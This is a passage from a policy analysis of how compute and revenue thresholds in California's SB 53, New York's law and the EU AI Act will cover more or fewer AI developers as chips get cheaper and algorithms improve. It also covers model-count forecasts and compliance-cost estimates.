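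The laws count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. A developer that switches from 16 to 8 bits therefore reaches 10^26 operations for roughly half the money, even if chip prices stay the same.

However, Epoch AI estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% range of 36 to 66%. The table applies those rates to the $70 million starting point.

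| Middle of | Cost of 10^26 at 36% a year | At 49% | At 66% | Operations that $100 million buys, at 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $70 million | $70 million | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $38 million | $32 million | $25 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $20 million | $14 million | $9 million | 7.0 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | $11 million | $6 million | $3 million | 1.6 × 10^27 |

Starting from $126 million instead would multiply the costs by 1.8. The later rows are extrapolated from only twelve quarters of uneven gains. Price-performance rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips. In its 2025 projection, Epoch had assumed growth of about 30% a year.

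The trend also describes purchase prices and rated speeds, but most startups rent their chips. Cloud companies don't have to pass on the whole gain to customers when chips are scarce, and Epoch AI wrote in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

Even at the rate in the slow column, many more companies could afford a run of 10^26 operations by 2028. At the central rate, a developer that spends a constant $10 million on each run would reach 10^26 operations in about 2029. It could already have passed the EU's threshold in mid-2024, when a run of that size cost $7 million. By mid-2028 the same run would cost about $1.4 million, which some university research groups could afford.

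For the leading developers, rising budgets have increased training compute much more than falling hardware prices have. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain from better chips gives about 5.2, close to the observed growth, so extra spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. These figures don't cover exactly the same periods, but Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it varied the assumptions behind its projected number of models above 10^26. Hardware efficiency affected that number much less than investment did. Startups that cross the threshold soon will do so mostly because they raised a lot of money.

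### How cost and revenue thresholds respond

A cost threshold automatically offsets falling computing prices. If $100 million buys 3.2 × 10^26 operations in mid-2026, a law with a 10^26-operation threshold that also requires $100 million in spending exempts runs between 10^26 and 3.2 × 10^26 operations. By mid-2028, it exempts runs up to 7.0 × 10^26 operations, or 4.9 × 10^26 if chips improve at the slow rate.

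Falling prices would have made SB 1047's cost test matter more over time. In 2024 it would have exempted at most a narrow band of runs just above 10^26, so Zvi Mowshowitz was about right that it made little practical difference then. By mid-2026 it would have exempted runs up to at least 1.8 × 10^26, even from the $126 million starting point. SB 53 has no such test, and New York removed its cost threshold, so the lighter duties in both states will apply to developers with smaller budgets as prices fall.

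A cost threshold slows the growth in the number of developers covered but can't stop it while budgets are growing. A startup that spends $10 million on a training run today and increases that spending 3.5-fold a year, the same rate as frontier developers, passes $100 million in less than two years.

Cheaper computing doesn't affect SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. A startup moves into the heavier tier as its sales grow. If its revenue is $50 million in 2026 and triples every year, it reaches $150 million in 2027, $450 million in 2028 and $1.35 billion in 2029, so the heavier duties begin in January 2030. If revenue only doubles each year, they begin a year later. The fixed threshold thus gives a successful challenger a few years' delay, and the delay is shorter if the market for AI grows faster.

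Some developers may stay below the revenue threshold for longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 paper on what separates leading developers from the rest, observes that efficiency gains lower the prices users pay for capabilities below the frontier. A developer that sells such capabilities could therefore have many customers and still earn less than $500 million.

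Cheaper computing also makes it easier for banks, carmakers and other companies with large revenues from other businesses to enter the heavier tier. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a 10^26 run would have cost 14% of that revenue in mid-2024. At the central rate, it costs about 6% in mid-2026 and under 3% in mid-2028.

### How fast algorithms improve

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. A capability that took 10^26 operations would then take 10^25 after 2.1 years if g is 3, or after 1.3 years if g is 6. By that point, a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, could be as capable as the models that the American thresholds of 10^26 first covered.

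The threefold figure is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on two standard collections of text, to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better methods. It found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so the tenfold fall could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years. The study measured performance by how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely tied to what people can do with the model.

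The sixfold figure comes from a broader measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

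The whole calculation depends on k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The first two Llama generations give fivefold and fourfold yearly gains, while Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range for k is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. If k is 50, the tenfold fall takes seven months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports estimates from three- to sixtyfold. Three to six is a fair working range, but a law should not depend on the difference between 1.3 and 2.1 years.

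Algorithmic progress has also been less steady than a yearly rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are built. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. The gains also depended on the amount of training compute. At about 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have cut compute needs only twentyfold in total, less than the gain from hardware over the same period.

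This dependence on scale suggests that big developers have benefited most, but 10^16 operations is ten billion times below the American threshold, so we can infer little from it about a startup at 10^25. The pattern could also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they kept making their runs larger. If compute were held fixed, they might look for methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

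### Whether developers spend the saving

Training compute at the frontier grew fivefold a year even as better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given capability. Pilz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of greater efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the largest investors too.

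They illustrate the two effects with three groups: large investors, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with little compute. As training becomes more efficient, the large investors reach a new capability first, then the companies, then the individuals and academics. By the time the later groups reach it, the large investors have something better, so a capability can spread widely without changing the order of the developers.

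A developer that wants to compete with the leaders therefore has to put its savings into larger training runs, so better algorithms will not keep it below 10^26. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it studied, while algorithmic advances shared across the industry were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. It concludes that a developer is unlikely to keep a lasting lead without rapidly increasing its compute.

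A developer that wants a model for a fixed purpose, such as sorting insurance claims, has no such reason to spend more. Suppose it spends $10 million on a run in mid-2024 and again in mid-2028. At the central hardware rate, its compute rises from 1.4 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25 operations. Both runs are below the American threshold, so the developer would have no obligations under SB 53 in either year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 2028 model matches one that would have taken 5.7 × 10^27 operations in 2024, or 57 times the threshold. Even at the slow rate of 1.8-fold a year, it matches one that would have taken about seven times the threshold.

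Over the same four years, a leader that started at 10^26 operations and increased its compute fivefold a year would reach about 6 × 10^28. The small developer's new model would be far more capable than its old one, but the leader's compute would have gone from seven times the small developer's to roughly 900 times.

Pilz and colleagues name conditions under which smaller developers do catch up. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for reading handwritten digits, further improvement is worth little once the leaders are near it. Diminishing returns to compute also help smaller developers catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) builds on this and argues that models from developers with modest budgets approach the leaders in the long run if at least some algorithmic progress is shared across the field. Secrecy slows this convergence. "Secret Sauce" found that the compute needed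 for the same capability differed by up to 61-fold between developers, so two equally capable models can easily lie on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

The claim that efficiency widens coverage is thus right about chips, but right about algorithms only under some conditions. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 commentary from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, handles this better than most critiques. It warns that the growing number of large runs will make the 10^26 threshold cover too many models, and that better training methods will let some risky models fall below it. These effects can occur at the same time for different developers.

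### Distillation

Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, separates capability from compute more abruptly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says this "decouples deployment capabilities from the original training run" because the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's performance.

Suppose a developer downloads Llama 3.1-405B and has it write a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on the text takes another 6 × 10^22. Together, the two steps use less than a tenth of the compute in the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of that in the American one.

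Under SB 53, a new model trained on another model's outputs does not obviously count as a modification of that model, and New York no longer has a special test for distilled models. A challenger that distils another company's model will therefore usually stay uncovered. A leader that distils its own model is still a frontier developer because of the larger model, but it may not have to publish a transparency report for the smaller one.

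The efficiency estimates miss most of the effect of distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 calculation because the compute used in the final training run doesn't reflect the larger model's contribution. Models below the thresholds may therefore be gaining strong capabilities faster than a sixfold yearly efficiency gain implies.

### Compute spent at answering time

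A developer can use extra computing when a model answers, either by using a reasoning model or by having a model attempt a question many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing laws and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to the computing used in answering. It suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10^24 in one that uses longer reasoning or repeated attempts, though this hundredfold reduction is not a measured average.

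Compute used for the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason counts toward SB 53's threshold, but compute used to answer queries does not. This suits small developers, because they pay for each query as they earn revenue but must pay for a large training run before they have anything to sell.

The substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that gains level off, so a model of GPT-4's quality might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in the compute used to answer questions, although laboratories are quickly learning to push those limits back. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler expected improvements made after the main training run to be worth up to 5 to 20 times more training compute, but not to let a model skip several generations. The first reasoning models came out a few months later and did better than the earlier trend predicted. Heim and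 Koessler also wrote that some of these techniques work best on larger models, so the leaders gain from them as well, and this point has held up better than their forecast.

Legislators can't easily add answering-time compute to the count, because a developer can't know before training how long its customers will make the model think. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and answering-time compute, but calls this measure imperfect. Someone would still have to choose the weights and predict the use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 for most models and adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in mid-2024 and would cost about $300,000 in mid-2026. Such a rule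 would cover the capable small models that the present thresholds miss, but also many startups and universities.

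## Forecasts under fixed and moving thresholds

Bigger budgets and cheaper chips push more training runs over a fixed threshold every year. In spring 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast about 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI forecast 235 by the start of 2030. At the mid-2025 ratio of models to developers, those figures would mean about 29 and 85 developers, although the ratio could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Raising the thresholds would slow this growth. The European Commission can raise its threshold itself, but California would need to pass a new law.

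### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning estimate the total computing available for AI and then divide it among models of different sizes. Their data come from Epoch's database of notable models, which includes models that, for example, cost more than $1 million to train or have more than a million monthly users. They use the 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 and leave out 2024 because new releases can take some months to appear in the database.

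Total training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year over that period. In a separate forecast written for the *AI 2027* scenario, all AI compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which yields 4.1-fold growth a year. They assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models for users and other work.

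They then use a pattern in how developers have divided training compute among models:

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of the year's largest run, A(m) is the share of the year's training compute that went to models of that size or smaller, and k has stayed close to 1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use 90% of the compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size use 9%. Each tenfold size band gets a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so every band contains about the same number of models.

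That number depends on the share of the year's training compute used by the largest run. In one of Kumar and Manning's examples, a share of 50% leaves room for about five models per band, while a share of 5% leaves room for about 56. They draw this share at random from between 5% and 50%, also vary k and the growth rate, and run the simulation 1,000 times.

A short formula comes close to their medians. With about 15 new models per band each year, the number of new models above a threshold T, in a year when the largest run is F, is roughly

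15 × log10(F/T).

If F grows 4.1-fold a year, the logarithm rises by 0.61, so each year adds about nine more models than the year before. The published medians imply 7 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. The total reaches 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the median total by then is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306.

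These intervals account for uncertainty about the inputs but not for models missing from the database. Models far smaller than those of the leading developers are less likely to qualify as notable, so the medians are probably too low, especially for the EU threshold. When Kumar and Manning gave smaller models a larger share of the compute, with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the medians rose to 113 models above 10^26 FLOP and 359 above 10^25.

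Kumar and Manning also ran their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. Their estimate for the end of 2024 is better evidence. It had a median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, though Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest training run to match GPT-4o.

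### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI first estimates the size of each year's largest training run from three of its six inputs: spending on hardware, the computing power a dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run. In the median scenario, the hardware for the largest run costs about $3 billion at the start of 2025 and $200 billion in 2030. Runs last 100 days at first and get about 13% longer each year.

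The other three inputs determine how many models use less compute than the largest. They are the number of notable models released each year (162 in 2030), the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute (11 in 2030), and the historical spread of models across levels of compute. Epoch draws models at random from that spread and counts those above the threshold.

The two alternative scenarios change spending and the number of models. In the conservative one, developers finish the computing clusters already under construction, spending then levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep up. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models are near the frontier in 2030. By the start of 2027, about 30 notable models are above 10^26 in the median scenario, 10 in the conservative one and 80 in the aggressive one. By the start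 of 2030, there are 235 in the median scenario, 61 in the conservative one and 528 in the aggressive one.

The high figure is much less likely than the other two. Epoch AI estimates that training all the models in the median scenario would take around 50 gigawatts in 2030, about half the power it expects AI data centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario would take 700 gigawatts, which Epoch considers plausible but unlikely.

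Epoch tested the method by extrapolating from data up to 2022 and comparing the result with the models released in 2024. The average error was five models, and it rose to 8.5 when Epoch used data only up to 2019. Epoch extrapolated training compute directly in these tests, so they did not check its assumptions about spending.

Epoch counts base training runs, so DeepSeek-R1, a further-trained version of DeepSeek's V3, doesn't add to the total. It counts only publicly known models and bases its projection on those with a compute estimate. This leaves out few models near the frontier but many that used less compute. In 2025, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were notable and had an estimate. With the median inputs, the largest run by 2030 would be about 2,000 times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would put that threshold roughly as far behind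 the leaders as 10^23 was in 2025. If the database missed the same proportion of models then, the true number above 10^26 would be around 900.

### How the forecasts compare with each other and with events

Epoch AI gives figures for the start of each year, and Kumar and Manning give them for the end, so the table aligns the dates. All figures are running totals of models above 10^26 FLOP.

| Date | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median | Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive |
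|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2025–26 | 7 (3–11) | 10 | |
| Turn of 2026–27 | 24 (12–38) | 30 | 10–80 |
| Turn of 2027–28 | 47 (27–81) | 80 | |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | | |
| Start of 2030 | | 235 | 61–528 |

The forecasts are close through 2026, but they draw on the same database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch's forecast then reaches 80 models a year before Kumar and Manning's, probably because of their different assumptions. Epoch's historical distribution has many more models at lower levels of compute, and Epoch expects more notable models every year. Kumar and Manning put about the same number of models in each compute band and reduce the share of compute spent on training after 2026.

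Only the first few months of the forecasts can be checked against public data. By July 2025, three models (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4) had public estimates above 10^26, already matching the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of the year. Epoch listed 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025, just inside Kumar and Manning's December range of 32 to 64.

Since then, the leading developers have published too little for outsiders to keep count. If this continues, the number of models with compute estimates above 10^26 could stay near three even if the true number passes thirty. The five companies with the most computing capacity have very probably all trained a model above 10^26. If each has released three such models, which is a guess, the total is 15. That is within Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2026 but half of Epoch's median.

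### From models to developers

Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work, and Kumar and Manning don't forecast it either. The simplest way to convert a forecast of models into a number of developers is to use Epoch's list from mid-2025, which had 33 models from twelve developers at the EU's threshold, an average of 2.75 models per developer.

| Forecast | Models | Developers at 2.75 models each |
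|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 9 (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26, start of 2027 | 30 (10–80) | 11 (4–29) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 29 (16–54) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 60 (37–111) |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26, start of 2030 | 235 (61–528) | 85 (22–192) |

The central figures for late 2026, 9 and 11 developers, fit the estimate that five to thirteen developers have any duties under SB 53, which was based mostly on computing capacity and revenue. Converting models to developers is much less certain for later years, because the average of 2.75 models per developer combines two very different groups. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 19 of the 33 models, an average of about 6.3 each, while the other nine developers averaged about 1.6.

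The number of developers therefore depends on how often the leaders release new models. Suppose five leaders each release three models a year above 10^26 from 2026 to 2028. They account for 45 of the 81 models, and at 1.6 models each, the remaining 36 come from about 23 other developers, for a total of 28 developers. If the leaders each release five models a year, they account for 75, and the other six come from about four developers, for a total of nine developers with the same 81 models.

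As the threshold falls further behind the frontier, more developers with a single model will probably pass it, which lowers the average number of models per developer. At an average of 1.5, 81 models would come from 54 developers.

The ratio should also vary by scenario. Kumar and Manning get their highest counts when the largest run takes a small share of the total, which they interpret as more developers competing at the frontier. Epoch's aggressive scenario likewise spreads investment widely, while one or two companies dominate its conservative scenario. Dividing every figure by 2.75 therefore probably overestimates the number of developers at the low end of the range and underestimates it at the high end.

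Neither forecast follows the legal definitions exactly. Both include models available only in China and omit any developer that has started its first training run above 10^26 but hasn't released anything.

SB 53's revenue test would reduce the number of developers with the heavier duties. Nine of the twelve developers on the 2025 list now clearly have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates. In late 2026 the group with lighter duties has at most three likely members and may have none. If three-quarters of 29 developers also exceeded $500 million at the end of 2028, about 22 would owe the heavier duties and seven the lighter ones. The proportion could well be lower, because a run of 10^26 operations may cost only about $14 million by then, which much smaller companies could afford. If half exceeded the revenue threshold, each group would have about 15 developers.

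The EU's systemic-risk tier has no revenue test, so the 60 developers in the table would face its full duties unless they rebutted the presumption or didn't offer their models in Europe.

### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning also consider a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their version, the regulator fixes the threshold for three months at a time, so developers know what it is when they start training.

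Under this rule, the median number of new models covered stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. A narrower rule that covers models trained with at least about a third of the largest run's compute gives 6 to 8 a year, and a wider one that goes down to about a thirtieth gives 20 to 24. A fixed threshold of 10^26 covers 17 new models in 2026 and 34 in 2028.

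This stability comes partly from the design of the forecast. Kumar and Manning put about the same number of models in each tenfold band every year, so the number in the band below the largest run can't steadily grow or shrink. That band actually held 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A relative threshold would probably prevent steady growth in the number of models covered, but that number could still double or halve from one year to the next.

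A relative threshold wouldn't necessarily be higher than the present ones. The largest publicly known run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25, half the American threshold. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by mid-2026, and the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. A regulator would have to know which figure was right, and because the companies that know keep it secret, it would need the legal power to make them report their largest runs.

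One company's larger training run could also release its competitors from their duties. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 and a developer with a model at 2 × 10^26 is covered. A rival then completes a run of 10^28, which moves the line to 10^27. If the developer next trains another model at 2 × 10^26, the rule no longer covers the developer, although the new model may be more capable than the old one. Kumar and Manning recognise this difficulty and write that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

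### Who can change the thresholds

Only the legislature can change California's thresholds. When Newsom signed SB 53, the office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend updates every year, taking account of technological developments, international standards and the views of interested groups. Legislators had removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The attorney general could then have responded to a growing number of covered developers without waiting for a vote, but could also have lowered the thresholds to cover small developers.

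The department does not appear to have published its first recommendations by late November 2026, when the law had been in force for less than eleven months.

Other legislatures have copied California's compute threshold, which makes it harder to change consistently, because raising it in California would not automatically raise it elsewhere. The Center for Data Innovation notes that New York, Illinois and a bipartisan draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, all use 10^26. It traces the figure to the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had passed that threshold, and finds no strong technical basis for it.

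The European Commission has more freedom because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a binding rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months, so the experts and governments presumably want a higher threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in late August, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

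If the Commission raised its threshold, the number of models above it would fall only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median estimates are 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep the total at about two dozen, a regulator would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years. Waiting to raise it also costs companies money, because those exempted by a later amendment can't recover what they already spent on compliance staff and procedures.

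Congress could override some of the state laws. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The draft builds on the company's June framework, which would leave out developers that have neither large AI revenue nor a large AI research budget. The law firm warns that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the final bill kept the framework's scope, a startup now subject to California's lighter requirements might face almost none. The draft is early, and there are several competing proposals.

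### Defining the frontier by capability

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace compute thresholds with a definition based on model capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address, such as mass casualties. It proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop the definition in consultation with the private sector and update it regularly.

Its main argument is that two equally capable models can now face different rules, for instance when one is distilled. It also objects that developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk will have to pay for risk frameworks and audits once they pass a fixed compute threshold.

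The EU already has part of such a system, because a provider can try to rebut the EU's presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. But each provider has to make its own case to the Commission, and that favours companies with experienced lawyers.

Capability tests have drawbacks for small developers as well. A company can estimate compute in advance, but it has to train a model before it can test whether the model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and such tests take expertise that many startups lack. A developer could spend heavily on testing only to learn that it has no duties. It would also be hard to impose duties during training, such as protecting the model from theft.

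Someone also has to choose the tests and passing scores. If the federal centre relied mainly on the leading companies for advice, those companies could help set a threshold that suited them. Lofgren and Eshoo had a similar fear about SB 1047. Frequent updates would make it harder for everyone else to plan.

The proposal's most serious difficulty is that its two aims may conflict. The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and also to keep the category to a "relatively small number of models". As training methods improve, more developers can build models with a given capability. If a model that can help a novice build a weapon costs $100 million to train this year and $5 million a few years later, a fixed capability threshold will eventually cover many small developers. A threshold that rises with the best models would keep the number small, but only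 by exempting models that legislators once considered dangerous. Compute thresholds have the same conflict, though it is less obvious there.

A compromise is to keep compute as a simple first filter and use capability tests to exempt models that turn out to be harmless. Developers below the compute threshold would not have to test their models. The filter would still miss small models with dangerous capabilities, unless regulators could also add individual models, as the European Commission can.

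### Newsom's proposal of November 2026

California may change its law before the Department of Technology has made its first recommendations. On November 18, 2026, the Governor announced proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its successors (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The proposals come from a report that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote with outside experts under a September executive order, so they are separate from SB 53's yearly review.

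It is unclear whom the new standards would cover. The governor's announcement promises "baseline standards for all AI developers". If that is meant literally, it would no longer be true that only a handful of companies have to comply. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency, describes the standards as applying to major developers of advanced models, and Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* refers to "large AI developers". The narrower reading is more plausible, because continuous independent testing of every company that develops AI would be unworkable. But "large" could mean SB 53's large frontier developers, every developer above 10^26 operations, or some new category.

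Some of the proposals would affect small frontier developers even if the thresholds did not change. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. SB 53's existing rules on both apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. If the independent testing also applied to all of them, a startup with one model above 10^26 operations would go from publishing a short report to paying for regular outside assessments. The experts also suggest a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud service that could help smaller developers by giving them cheaper access to computing.

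None of this is binding until legislators pass a bill, and until then California's thresholds remain 10^26 operations and $500 million. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, according to CalMatters. Saxena reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that Newsom wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. If that fails, his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

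## Whether a small count answers the charge

Probably five to ten developers are subject to the heavier duties under SB 53. Even if that count is right, it covers companies already at the frontier, while the charge of entrenchment is about companies trying to reach it. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, says the firm wants more than "a small handful of companies" working at the frontier. For him, the small number of covered developers is part of the problem, and a law that made it harder for others to reach the frontier would do damage even if it covered very few companies.

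### Holding back below a threshold

A developer might stay small to avoid the duties. Brookings reports that some observers fear a "regulatory cliff", where companies keep their training runs just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue below $500 million. a16z expects companies to game any threshold, for instance by outsourcing training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act's compliance costs tempt firms to avoid its requirements, and that its heavy fines push them to do so by technically legal means. The paper cites costs of up to €400,000 or 17% of development spending, but these figures seem to come from studies of high-risk applications, so they are a poor guide to the costs for frontier models.

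Better figures exist, though all are rough. One set comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an op-ed from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. Rinehart asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours of work it would take to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. They are probably too high for New York's current law, because Rinehart describes the bill as requiring regular outside audits, which the current law does not require.

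The US Commerce Department also estimated the work required by a reporting rule it proposed for frontier developers under President Biden. It expected 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to Rinehart (2025) in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Three trade groups called this far too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Such official estimates have a bad record. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one underestimate of up to $270 million and one overestimate of more than 12 million hours.

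The highest figure comes from an organisation that wanted stricter rules. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) put the cost of complying with an early draft of the EU act at about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations. It assumed five extra staff working for about five months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation that the model fails and has to repeat, technical documentation and a quality management system.

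The table compares these figures with SB 53's revenue threshold and with $32 million, the central estimate of what 10^26 operations cost in mid-2026. It converts hours to dollars at $395 an hour, the highest rate Rinehart cites.

| Estimate | Cost per company | Share of a $32 million run | Share of $500 million revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE bill, first year (Rinehart) | $420,000 to $1.1 million | 1.3–3.5% | 0.08–0.22% |
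| Federal reporting rule, official estimate | $130,000 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Same rule, payments executive's estimate | $570,000 to $815,500 | 1.8–2.5% | 0.11–0.16% |
| Early EU draft, at 10^26 (The Future Society) | About $1.5 million | 4.7% | 0.3% |

Even if the highest figure were five times too low, the correct figure would be only 1.5% of $500 million. The shares in the third column overstate the burden, because a developer spends much more on a model than the cost of its final run. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, an a16z article, estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost comes earlier, in research and failed attempts. At 90%, a $32 million run would be part of a $320 million project, and $1.5 million would be about 0.5% of the total. Spending is higher still at the frontier, where *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts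 this year's training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027.

A startup that passes 10^26 has to meet only SB 53's lighter duties, which should cost much less than anything in the table except perhaps the official estimate. The heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. Suppose they cost $1.5 million a year and a company keeps ten cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. Giving up $15 million in sales would then cost it as much as complying, so it would gain from limiting its sales only if it expected revenue between $500 million and $515 million. A startup whose sales double every year is unlikely to fall in such a narrow range, and would soon outgrow it.

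For a small company, the distraction of compliance may matter more than the money. Guido Appenzeller, an investor at a16z, describes AI startups with seven employees, most of them with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law. He says writing an impact report would slow such a company down substantially. Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, replied to similar complaints about the original RAISE bill that an incident report could be two sentences long, and that none of the 9,000 New York startups cited by the bill's opponents would have to do anything. Appenzeller's example is a weak objection to SB 53, which requires no impact report from a small developer, but a much stronger one to the EU's systemic-risk tier, where a seven-person company with one large model has the full set of duties.

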